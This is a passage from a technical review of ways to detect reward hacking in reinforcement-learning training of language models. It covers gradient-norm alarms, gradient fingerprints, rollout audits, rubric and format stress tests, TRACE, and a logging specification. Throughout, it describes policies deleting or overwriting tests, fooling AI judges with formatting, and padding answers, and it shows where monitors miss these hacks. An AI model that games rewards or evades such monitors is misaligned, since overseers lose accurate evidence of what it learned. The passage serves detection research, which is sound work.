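| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 97 |

Both gradients peak at $p = 0.5$, so an alarm on a rising gradient norm would trigger about halfway through learning any behaviour. (The noise scale is exactly 0 only because there is a single logit.) A late fall in the norm isn't reassuring either, since it shows only that the reward has nearly stopped responding to further changes in the policy. In the format-only run, the reward's gradient vanished once every rollout carried the tags, and by then the model had lost most of its ability to do arithmetic.

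Normalisation also changes the shape of the reward curve. With the plain gradient, $p$ takes 1.6 times as long to rise from 0.02 to 0.10 as it then takes to reach 0.90. With the normalised gradient, it takes 0.8 times as long. Someone comparing two runs could mistake this effect of normalisation for a difference in what the policies learned.

A real policy has many parameters, and the gradient for each is the logit gradient multiplied by how strongly that parameter affects the logit. Those sensitivities may well differ between deleting a test and repairing a bug. Any difference that telemetry can detect between hacking and honest runs must come from these sensitivities, and we can't tell from the algebra whether it is large or consistent.

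### What GRPO maximises instead of the reward

Telemetry is on firmer ground with the reward-to-update gap. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective GRPO's updates raise when rewards are pass or fail. If $p$ is now the pass rate on one prompt, ordinary policy gradients follow $\nabla p$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives

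$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

Ignoring ratio clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while the reward curve plots the average of $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this function is standard in statistics, where it evens out the variance of a measured proportion. It is steepest near 0 and 1, so small changes on very hard or very easy prompts carry more weight in GRPO's objective than in the mean reward.

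The two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose the pass rates on two prompts go from 0.10 and 0.44 to 0 and 0.56. The mean reward plotted on the reward curve rises from 0.27 to 0.28, but the arcsine objective being optimised falls from 1.05 to 0.85.

The arcsine exaggerates how much GRPO favours rare successes at the group sizes people use, because it is exact only for very large groups. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same arcsine result for that idealised case. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups. With eight rollouts, the slope of the objective at $p = 0.02$ is 2.57, compared with 7.14 for the arcsine, and it never exceeds $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. In the two-prompt example, the eight-rollout objective still falls, but only by about 0.01.

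The gap also depends on the trainer's settings. Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and as that constant grows, the objective moves back towards $p$. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division, which makes the objective the mean pass rate again, apart from a constant factor. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives this factor as $(G-1)/G$ for groups of size $G$.

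Ratio clipping, the KL penalty and Adam also change the updates. Adam divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{v}$, which changes the path to the points where the gradient is zero but not the points themselves. This may affect which of several rewarded behaviours the policy learns first.

A program with access to the trainer's state and the pass rate on each prompt can compute all of these effects. None of them depends on the intended objective, so they provide no information about the gap between that objective and the reward.

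The rescaling also does not make hacks less attractive in the end. On any single prompt, the arcsine increases with the pass rate. As Davis and Recht point out, a flexible enough policy maximises either one by putting all its probability on outputs that the checker accepts, which include the hacks.

### Sharp maxima and inaccurate rewards

A more ambitious proposal links the gradient norm to the accuracy of the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting, but a low score if the formatting were slightly different.

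The derivation starts from a maximum that is flat in parameter space, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the proxy reward. If outputs are points in a continuous space, the policy adds Gaussian noise to a mean output, and the proxy is smooth, then small changes to the output also barely change the proxy reward. Similar outputs therefore rarely have very different proxy rewards.

The next step assumes that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between outputs. Two outputs within distance $\delta$ can then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair.

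Ackermann and his co-authors measure the error with the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual training loss for reward models. A reward model predicts that one output beats another with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in their scores and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner. If $P$ is the probability that two sampled outputs form one of these overly sharp pairs, then

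$$\text{proxy's loss} - \text{true reward's loss} \ \ge\ 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and one pair in ten too sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013. Sharp pairs imply that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy can be badly wrong even if it has no sharp pairs.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover language models, because text isn't a continuous space and there is no agreed distance between two answers. The paper concedes this, and also that a true reward for mathematics may not be smooth in any useful sense, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

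One experiment trained Pythia 1B, a small open-weight model, to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the gold score. Every 200 steps, the trainer replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy (a reference reset). After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss and the sharpness all fell. The experiment measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward from 32 random changes to the parameters.

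Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

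### Is the gradient norm an alarm or a training aid?

The idea worked well as a training aid. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective. To estimate the gradient of this penalty, the trainer takes a tiny trial step, measures the gradient again on the same rollouts and compares the two measurements. In one setup, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K test problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5. "Rules" means that a program checked the answer.

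| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The gains are largest with the judge, the reward that the policy could most easily fool. The results for the 0.5B model are averages over three seeds. The comparison may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks and a better-chosen KL weight might have narrowed the difference. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they tuned both, and gradient regularisation still did better than the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a 0.5B model's answers to reference answers 18.5 per cent of the time with gradient regularisation and 16.9 per cent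 with the KL penalty. For a 3B model, the figures were 59.2 and 52.8 per cent.

The paper also reports less hacking on MATH, a set of harder problems with a rule-based reward. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent without a penalty and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent with gradient regularisation. The drop without a penalty is reward hacking only in a loose sense, because the policy exploited no flaw in the checker. The trainer used Dr. GRPO, whose gradient is small on prompts with a very low pass rate, so some neglect of hard questions is expected.

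None of these results tests a working detector. Ackermann and colleagues plot the correlation but give no coefficient, threshold or false-alarm rate, and they don't test Adam's moments, the cosine or the noise scale as detectors. In the summarisation run, the norm was highest just after each reset, when the reward was rising fastest. The two-action example predicts the same pattern for honest learning. A fair test would need a benign control run that learns equally fast. It would also need to rule out response length as the cause, because longer outputs can add more terms to the gradient.

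A penalty on the norm can be useful if it only makes hacking less likely on average, even if it sometimes slows honest learning and loses a little reward. An alarm based on the norm has to distinguish hacking from honest learning in a particular run. Using the penalty also makes the norm less useful for monitoring, because training then pushes it down directly.

The paper warns that if the proxy has a flat maximum in the wrong place, regularisation could cause hacking and monitoring the norm could mislead, though it reports no known proxy of this kind. But a pass/fail test with an exploit that always passes looks very much like one. In the deletion world, as $p$ approaches 1, the gradient vanishes and small changes to the logit barely affect the reward, so the policy sits on a flat maximum while deleting every test.

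Resetting the reference model causes a separate problem for a monitor that tracks KL divergence. Each reset returns the logged KL to zero, so the curve no longer shows the distance from the starting model. If training fully optimises each round, $k$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ produce the same policy as one round with weight $\beta/k$. With a raw pass/fail reward and $\beta = 0.5$, an exploit's frequency rises from 2 per cent to 13 per cent after one round and 99.8 per cent after five.

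### Gradient fingerprints for single responses

A gradient norm reduces a whole batch to one number. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* instead uses a method called GRIFT, which computes a gradient vector for each response.

1. Pick the five layers that change the model's hidden representations most.
2. Attach small trainable adapters to those layers and compute the gradient that would make the response more likely, whatever reward it earned.
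3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Have an expert, in practice a GPT model, read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster is the hacking one.
6. Score every response by its relative distance from the two centres.

GRIFT uses much more than training statistics, because step 1 reads activations and step 5 adds a judgement about the task that isn't in the reward code. Removing step 1 lowered F1 on a set of logic questions from 83 to 73 per cent at the first checkpoint. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.) A version that never read activations directly would therefore still work, but less well.

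The researchers tested it on three tasks. In the mathematics task, the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number, and the programming task leaked its solution in a similar way. The logic task used questions from a law school admission test, and the policy could earn reward by guessing among the options. For the first two tasks, a response counted as a hack if it was correct with the true hint and wrong with a false one. For the third, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

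GRIFT scored an F1 of about 80 per cent on both logic and programming. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer, scored about 60 per cent on both. A language model that checked the reasoning for hacks scored about 40 per cent on logic and 10 per cent on programming. On the mathematics task, GRIFT started at 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for clustering the hidden representations directly. GRIFT's score fell to 16 per cent at step 20, when over 90 per cent of responses were hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

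These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common each class is. In samples from the first checkpoint, 226 of 258 logic responses were hacks, while 261 of 370 mathematics responses were honest. If F1 is calculated for hacks, labelling every logic response a hack scores 93 per cent, compared with GRIFT's 83. If it is calculated for honest responses, labelling every mathematics response honest scores 83 per cent, compared with GRIFT's 77. So unless the score averages over both classes, giving every response the same label would have beaten GRIFT on one of the two tasks. The comparison with the other detectors is more informative, since they were tested on the same responses.

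The make-up of the clusters is easier to interpret. At the first mathematics checkpoint, 80 per cent of the responses in the "honest" cluster were honest, compared with 36 per cent in the other. In programming, the figures were 59 and 10 per cent. These gaps show that the fingerprints carry information about hacking, but about two fifths of the responses in the "honest" programming cluster were hacks, even though the expert had called all the sampled responses in that cluster honest.

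That was still enough to improve training. The researchers stopped the mathematics run before hacking dominated, used GRIFT to filter the policy's correct answers and fine-tuned the model on what remained. True accuracy rose from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent, compared with 35.0 after filtering with TRACE and 32.0 after random selection. It reached 48.4 per cent with training on prompts without the leaked answers, and ended at 5.7 when the original run continued without intervention.

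The same experiments also recorded the gradient norm of each response, so the norm can be checked on its own. The table gives the means and standard deviations.

| Task and step | Hacking responses | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 0.33 ± 0.45 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| Logic, step 10 | 0.36 ± 0.42 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |

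The groups overlap almost completely, and in mathematics the sign of the difference changes between checkpoints. Even in the last row, where the gap is largest relative to the spread, a randomly chosen hack would have the larger norm only about 65 per cent of the time if both groups were normally distributed. These norms leave out the reward, so they don't directly contradict the rise that Ackermann et al. saw in the norm of the whole update. GRIFT discards the norms by scaling every fingerprint to length 1. Its clusters were separated by the direction of each response's gradient, which a log of norms doesn't record.

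## What is the smallest extra measurement that reveals the gap?

Any measurement whose result depends on the intended objective can help tell two objectives apart, even if it is small and unreliable. The training log doesn't help because it is the same whatever the designers intended. In the two-action example, suppose a team gives the deletion world a 10 per cent chance. A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten reads one rewarded rollout and reports that it deletes the test. That probability should rise to 50 per cent, and to 90 per cent if a second, equally accurate and independent reviewer agrees.

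### Reading a random sample of rollouts

The most direct measurement is to draw rollouts at random and give each a reference score, which could be a person's verdict or the result of a stricter test suite that training never uses. If a share $h$ of rollouts are hacks, a sample of $n$ independent rollouts contains at least one with probability $1-(1-h)^n$. For that probability to reach 95 per cent,

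$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)},$$

which is roughly $3/h$ when $h$ is small.

| Share of rollouts that are hacks | Sample size if the audit recognises every hack | Sample size if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Common hacks therefore take few rollouts to find. The Qwen3-4B model that learned to overwrite its test function hacked 79 per cent of the time, and at that rate two rollouts will usually include at least one hack. Rare hacks take many more rollouts to find, and a sample with no hacks never rules them out. Finding none in 299 rollouts shows only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

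False positives matter too. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest rollouts has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 299 honest rollouts, so someone should recheck each flagged rollout before stopping a run.

With a pass/fail reward, the team can review fewer rollouts by sampling only those that passed, since a hack earns reward by definition. If 20 per cent of rollouts pass and 1 per cent are hacks, then 5 per cent of the passing rollouts are hacks, and a sample of 59 instead of 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The saving shrinks as the pass rate rises and nearly disappears when almost all rollouts pass.

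The sample should also cover many prompts. Suppose an exploit works on only 1 per cent of prompts, and the policy always uses it on those prompts. A sample of 304 rollouts made up of 38 complete groups of eight covers only 38 prompts, so it has a 32 per cent chance of including the exploit. Taking one rollout from each of 299 prompts raises the chance to 95 per cent.

A person needs about ten hours to read 299 rollouts at two minutes each, which is practical once or twice in a run but not at every checkpoint. A stricter test suite checks the same rollouts in seconds. An AI agent that reads rollout logs, discussed in the next section, takes longer than the test suite but less time than a person.

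An audit can also measure how large the gap is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact reference score for every rollout. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can work out exactly which features matter.

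One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model lost no reward for citing extra ones. After 150 training steps, the flawed reward on 96 held-out cases was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late rollout, the model cited eight features when three were enough. Word counts stayed unremarkable, so an alarm on response length would have missed this. The 0.273 gap between the two scores was easy to see with 96 cases because the uncertainty on the starting score was only 0.020.

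### Checking the scorer before training

A team can also audit the reward before training a policy. Arunkumar and colleagues took 60 requests and generated explanations of known quality for each, including faithful, partial, padded and wrong ones. They measured each reward's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The selection error was 0.208 for the reward that ignored padding and 0.504, about what random choice would give, for a reward that checked only whether the model named the right decision.

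Selection error alone doesn't predict the effect of training. The decision-only reward had the worst selection error, but the true score fell only to 0.714. Nearly every rollout soon earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The prediction also requires the direction of the scorer's errors, because policies exploit the scorers that overrate answers. A short pilot run is needed too, to see how quickly the reward saturates.

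Training on the padding-blind reward produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. The size of the difference did not replicate. These results come from models of about 4 billion parameters on one narrow kind of task. The check can find only weaknesses that somebody has written a test text for, so a scorer with an unknown exploit would pass it.

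### The alternatives in order of cost

Several other methods replace some of the judgement in an audit with computation or an assumption about the task. This table ranks them roughly by how much extra work they need, though the order depends on how expensive the judges are.

| Method | What it needs beyond scalar metrics | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer check | Test texts of known quality | Once, before training |
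| Train–evaluation coupling ratio | Reward on held-out prompts | None if the team already runs evaluations |
| Random audit | Rollout text and a reference score | 59 to 299 judgements for hacks at 5% to 1% |
| Self-internalisation gap | A written rubric and token probabilities | 3,000 new outputs per checkpoint |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Rollout text and access to the scorer | Ten rewrites, each scored, per output |
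| TRACE | Written reasoning and the ability to cut it short | Several forced answers per output |
| Importance sampling | Known exploits and a second fine-tuned model | Extra training, then new outputs at each checkpoint |

### Comparing training reward with held-out reward

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a hacking diagnostic based on how fast two reward curves level off. If a reward starts at $R_0$ and approaches a plateau $R_\infty$ at rate $\lambda$, then

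$$-\log\big(R_\infty - R(t)\big) = \lambda t - \log(R_\infty - R_0),$$

which is a straight line with slope $\lambda$. They estimate the slope in a rolling window, once for the training reward and once for the reward on held-out prompts. The coupling ratio is

$$\rho(t) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{eval}}(t)}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}(t)|}.$$

They read a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio falling towards 0 as a sign of hacking.

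Ghosh and colleagues trained three open-weight models on GSM8K, with two seeds and groups of 4 or 16 rollouts. At group size 4, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a pattern they call the hacking signature. The healthiest run used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at group size 16, and its ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80 per cent of training.

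The evidence doesn't support attributing the low ratios to reward hacking. The reward compared the final answer with the correct one, the researchers planted no loophole, and they labelled no rollouts as hacks. Ordinary poor generalisation, where a model learns its training problems faster than it learns to solve new ones, would produce the same lag.

The paper's transfer results also suggest real learning rather than reward hacking. The DeepSeek run with the supposed hacking signature, trained at group size 4, scored 40.25 per cent on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. The model scored 25.64 per cent before training and 30.83 per cent after training at group size 16. The group-size-4 run's single-attempt accuracy was at least as high as before training on all eight outside benchmarks.

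The ratio is also sensitive to the fitted plateau. Suppose the held-out reward is 0.6 and its true plateau is 0.7. Fitting a plateau of 0.8 instead doubles the remaining distance, which halves the estimated rate and turns a ratio of 1 into 0.5. Such errors are quite possible here, because evaluations were 100 steps apart and most fits to the held-out curves at group size 4 were poor, with an $R^2$ of about 0.55 to 0.69. Late in training, the training rate approaches zero, so the ratio fluctuates for purely numerical reasons.

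A more basic problem is that the held-out reward usually comes from the same scorer as the training reward. In the format-only run at the start, held-out answers scored by the same tag check would also have approached a perfect score while the arithmetic collapsed. The coupling ratio could detect a hack that depends on something specific to the training prompts, such as leaked answers, but it misses any exploit that works equally well on new prompts.

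Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this failure when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A language model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, applied the same rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward on held-out prompts rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A coupling ratio based on GPT-4o-mini's scores would probably have looked healthy.

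### The self-internalisation gap

The panel made three calls to a frontier model for every answer, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a substitute that the policy could supply itself. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same answers were with and without the rubric. For question $x_i$, rubric $C_i$ and answers $o_{ij}$, the self-internalisation gap is

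$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i, C_i)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $N = 300$ and $K = 10$. If an answer averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, it contributes −0.2. On average the gap is negative, and $-\Delta$ estimates a KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

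When the rubric is in the prompt, the policy presumably writes answers aimed at meeting its criteria. If training teaches the policy to meet them without the rubric, its answers move closer to those it writes with the rubric, and the gap closes. Learning to exploit the checker's errors need not have this effect. The method therefore relies on the policy's own interpretation of the rubric for outside information, and it works only if that interpretation is better than the checker's.

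In each of the four main runs (two subjects, each with a weak and a strong checker), the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that rise and flatten together will correlate strongly. In both weak-checker runs, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed, while the checker's reward kept climbing until about the final checkpoint. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

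An outside benchmark also supports stopping early. On HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The gap behaved similarly with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but each configuration used only one seed.

The method misses flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual accuracy fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the policy learned to write long answers with more claims, some of them false. The self-internalisation gap kept closing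 throughout this run, so anyone monitoring it would have concluded that the model was still improving.

No such diagnostic exists yet for a reward from unit tests. A developer could put the task's specification in the prompt instead of a rubric, but the medical and science experiments don't show whether that would work.

### Changing the format of an answer

An Evaluator Stress Test starts from the assumption that a good answer should keep its score when only its formatting changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of each answer with altered formatting, for example turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make another five by paraphrasing or condensing the content while leaving the format alone. If $J$ is the scorer, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average loss of score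 from the format changes and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average loss from the content changes. The test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$, and an answer counts as gaming if $G$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.6.

The paper offers a guarantee. Let $H$ be the score that humans would give. If $G > \tau$, then the scorer overrates the answer by at least

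$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\text{cnt}} - \delta,$$

minus a further term for mistakes in checking the rewrites. The guarantee assumes that a valid rewrite changes the human score by at most $\delta$, which the paper puts at no more than 0.15. Automatic checks of similarity and of mutual entailment between the two texts are supposed to enforce this.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\tau = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the guaranteed gap is positive only if $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ exceeds 0.10. In the paper's own example of format gaming, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = 0.31$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = -0.12$, so the guaranteed gap is −0.18 even if the rewrites are perfect. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish any gap for this answer, although the judge scored it 8.2 out of 10 and humans scored it 5.1. $G$ is 1.63, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the paper claims.

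The proof also requires that the scorer not underrate the reformatted answer, a condition the paper doesn't state. Suppose humans give both versions 0.8, while the scorer gives the original 0.8 and the reformatted version 0.5. With $\Delta_{\text{cnt}} = 0.1$, $G$ is 0.75 and the formula implies an overrating of 0.15 when $\delta = 0$, but the scorer has rated the original correctly. The test has detected that the scorer is sensitive to format, which doesn't show that a policy is exploiting that sensitivity.

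The stress test therefore has to be judged by its results. On 1,200 human-labelled answers, an ensemble that combined it with two other detectors had a precision of 71.7 per cent and a recall of 75.2 per cent. The headline figures of 74.2 and 78.6 per cent match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Removing the stress test lowered the ensemble's F1 from 73.4 to 69.4 per cent.

Akter and colleagues also report that, in runs with ten checkpoints, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before humans noticed a decline. This lead can't be credited to the format test alone, because the alarms in the summarisation example came from another detector in the ensemble, which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, that correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61, and the alarm came at checkpoint 4. Tracking the correlation requires fresh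 human scores, so this part of the early warning depends on an audit. The lead is also measured to the point where humans preferred the policy's answers less than half the time, and the gaming may have begun much earlier.

By itself, the stress test caught 76.4 per cent of the exploits that depended on format. It caught only 14.2 per cent of confident hallucinations, 11.7 per cent of sycophantic answers and 18.3 per cent of fabricated citations, because turning a false claim into a bullet point doesn't change its score. The test could also raise false alarms on honest answers in which headers or lists help the reader.

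### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE, a comparison method in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than solving the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cut a model's written reasoning at various points, force an answer at each and plot the expected reward against the share of reasoning used. The area under this curve is the TRACE score. A model that can earn the reward after a tenth of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that needs nine tenths scores about 0.1. The threshold is the policy's average score before training.

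When a Qwen2.5-3B model was trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers, its TRACE score rose sharply once it began to hack. The score stayed flat in a run without the loophole. KL divergence and reasoning length moved similarly in both runs, so neither could be used to detect the hacking. TRACE detected hacking with an F1 near 100 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for a much larger model that read the reasoning.

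TRACE cannot run when the policy writes no reasoning, as happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to earn reward by including the keyword "else" in its code. It would also miss exploits that take as much work as doing the task, and it might raise a false alarm when a model has legitimately become good enough to reach answers early.

### Estimating exploits before they become common

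An audit needs thousands of rollouts to find a hack at a rate of one in a thousand. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such rates with fewer samples by making the exploits more likely and then correcting for it. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits to create a "donor". They took the opening words of the donor's reasoning, placed them at the start of the original model's reasoning and let the original model finish. For one problem $t$, with $m$ openings $y_i$, the estimated exploit probability is

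$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i \mid t)}{q(y_i \mid t)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the opening's probabilities under the original model and the donor. An opening that is a million times likelier under the donor therefore counts for a millionth of an exploit.

The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b to imitate examples of exploits, without reinforcement learning, and tested it on coding problems with other kinds of loophole. They also measured the true rate by brute force, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

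| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Early estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. At checkpoint 1, the estimate implied one exploit in about 300 million outputs, but the real rate was about one in 3,400. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by 50%. A few heavily weighted openings dominated the average in some later estimates and pushed them above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

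The trend in the estimates predicted hacking better than their level did. The researchers fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict which exploit types would eventually exceed a 10 per cent rate. With the longer of two early cutoffs, every type that exceeded that rate had a steeper slope than every type that did not. But only six of the 16 cases exceeded it, and eight of the other ten came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI concedes that telling those eight apart from the six is much easier than predicting which of several similar reinforcement-learning runs will hack.

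The method also requires somebody to know the exploits in advance, both to train the donor and to recognise a success. Even for known exploits, it missed most of the early ones, because it used openings about cheating and most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention it. Of 56 successful exploits examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7 per cent of 192 at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. Plain sampling doesn't rely on such openings, and it found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at checkpoint 1.

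## What must be logged to compare detectors fairly?

Researchers have tested the detectors described so far on different runs, with different labels and different definitions of onset, so the published results can't be used to rank them. A fair comparison would test every detector on the same recorded runs, some with hacking and some without, and score it against labels withheld from it. Researchers have to record the runs during training, because each update overwrites the model that produced the previous batch.

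### A logging specification

| What to record | Reason | Recoverable later? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and text of every rollout, including those the trainer discards | Text-based detectors and audits need it | No |
| Each reward component, total reward and advantage, per rollout | Averages hide which prompts and components drive a rise | Only by rescoring the text with the same scorer |
| Log-probability of each rollout under the policy and the reference model | Gives KL divergence, importance weights and an estimate of entropy | Reference model: yes. Policy: only with that step's weights |
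| Gradient norm before clipping, overall and by layer | Clipping makes large gradients look alike | Only by repeating the step |
| Norms of the update and of Adam's two moments, by layer | Separates a large gradient from a large change in the parameters | Only by repeating the step |
| Seeds, data order, software versions and settings | Repeats and control runs depend on them | No |
| Periodic checkpoints with optimiser state | Allows a restart from the middle of the run | No |
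| Reference score, stored where no detector can read it | Supplies the labels | Yes, if the text is enough to judge the rollout |

The policy's log-probabilities should be logged during training, because the policy changes at every step and they can't be recomputed later unless somebody saved that step's weights. The reference model stays fixed, so anyone with the saved text can compute its log-probabilities later. With both, an analyst can estimate the KL divergence even if the trainer never logged it. The policy's average negative log-probability also estimates its entropy, provided the trainer samples from the policy's unmodified probabilities.

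Discarded rollouts need to be logged because some trainers keep only groups with nonzero advantages. Once an exploit works on every rollout for a prompt, the group's advantages are all zero and such a trainer drops it. A log of only the remaining rollouts would then show hacking becoming rarer when it was actually becoming more common.

Logging text alone may not be enough for agents that use tools. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 attempts at agent benchmarks, but the benchmarks' ordinary records were almost never enough to establish whether an exploit had affected the score. These attempts were by finished models, but a training log for similar tasks would have the same gap unless the scorer also logged its actions, such as which files it read and which tests it ran.

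Labels should distinguish attempted hacks from successful ones. If an agent deletes a failing test and another test still fails, it has cheated without gaining any reward. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained several detectors on each kind of label and measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hack above a random honest attempt. On tasks with editable tests, detectors trained to find any attempted shortcut detected these attempts with an AUC of 0.95 or more. Detectors trained only on successful exploits had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same attempts, and most ranked them below honest work. These detectors had few successful exploits to learn from, but a log that didn't separate attempts from successes would have hidden their poor performance on attempts.

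Most of these records are small. Logging ten 4-byte numbers for each of 512 rollouts per step takes about 20 MB over 1,000 steps. If each rollout has 500 tokens, the token IDs take about 1 GB and the log-probability of every token takes another 1 GB. Logging four norms for each of 400 weight matrices at every step adds 6 MB.

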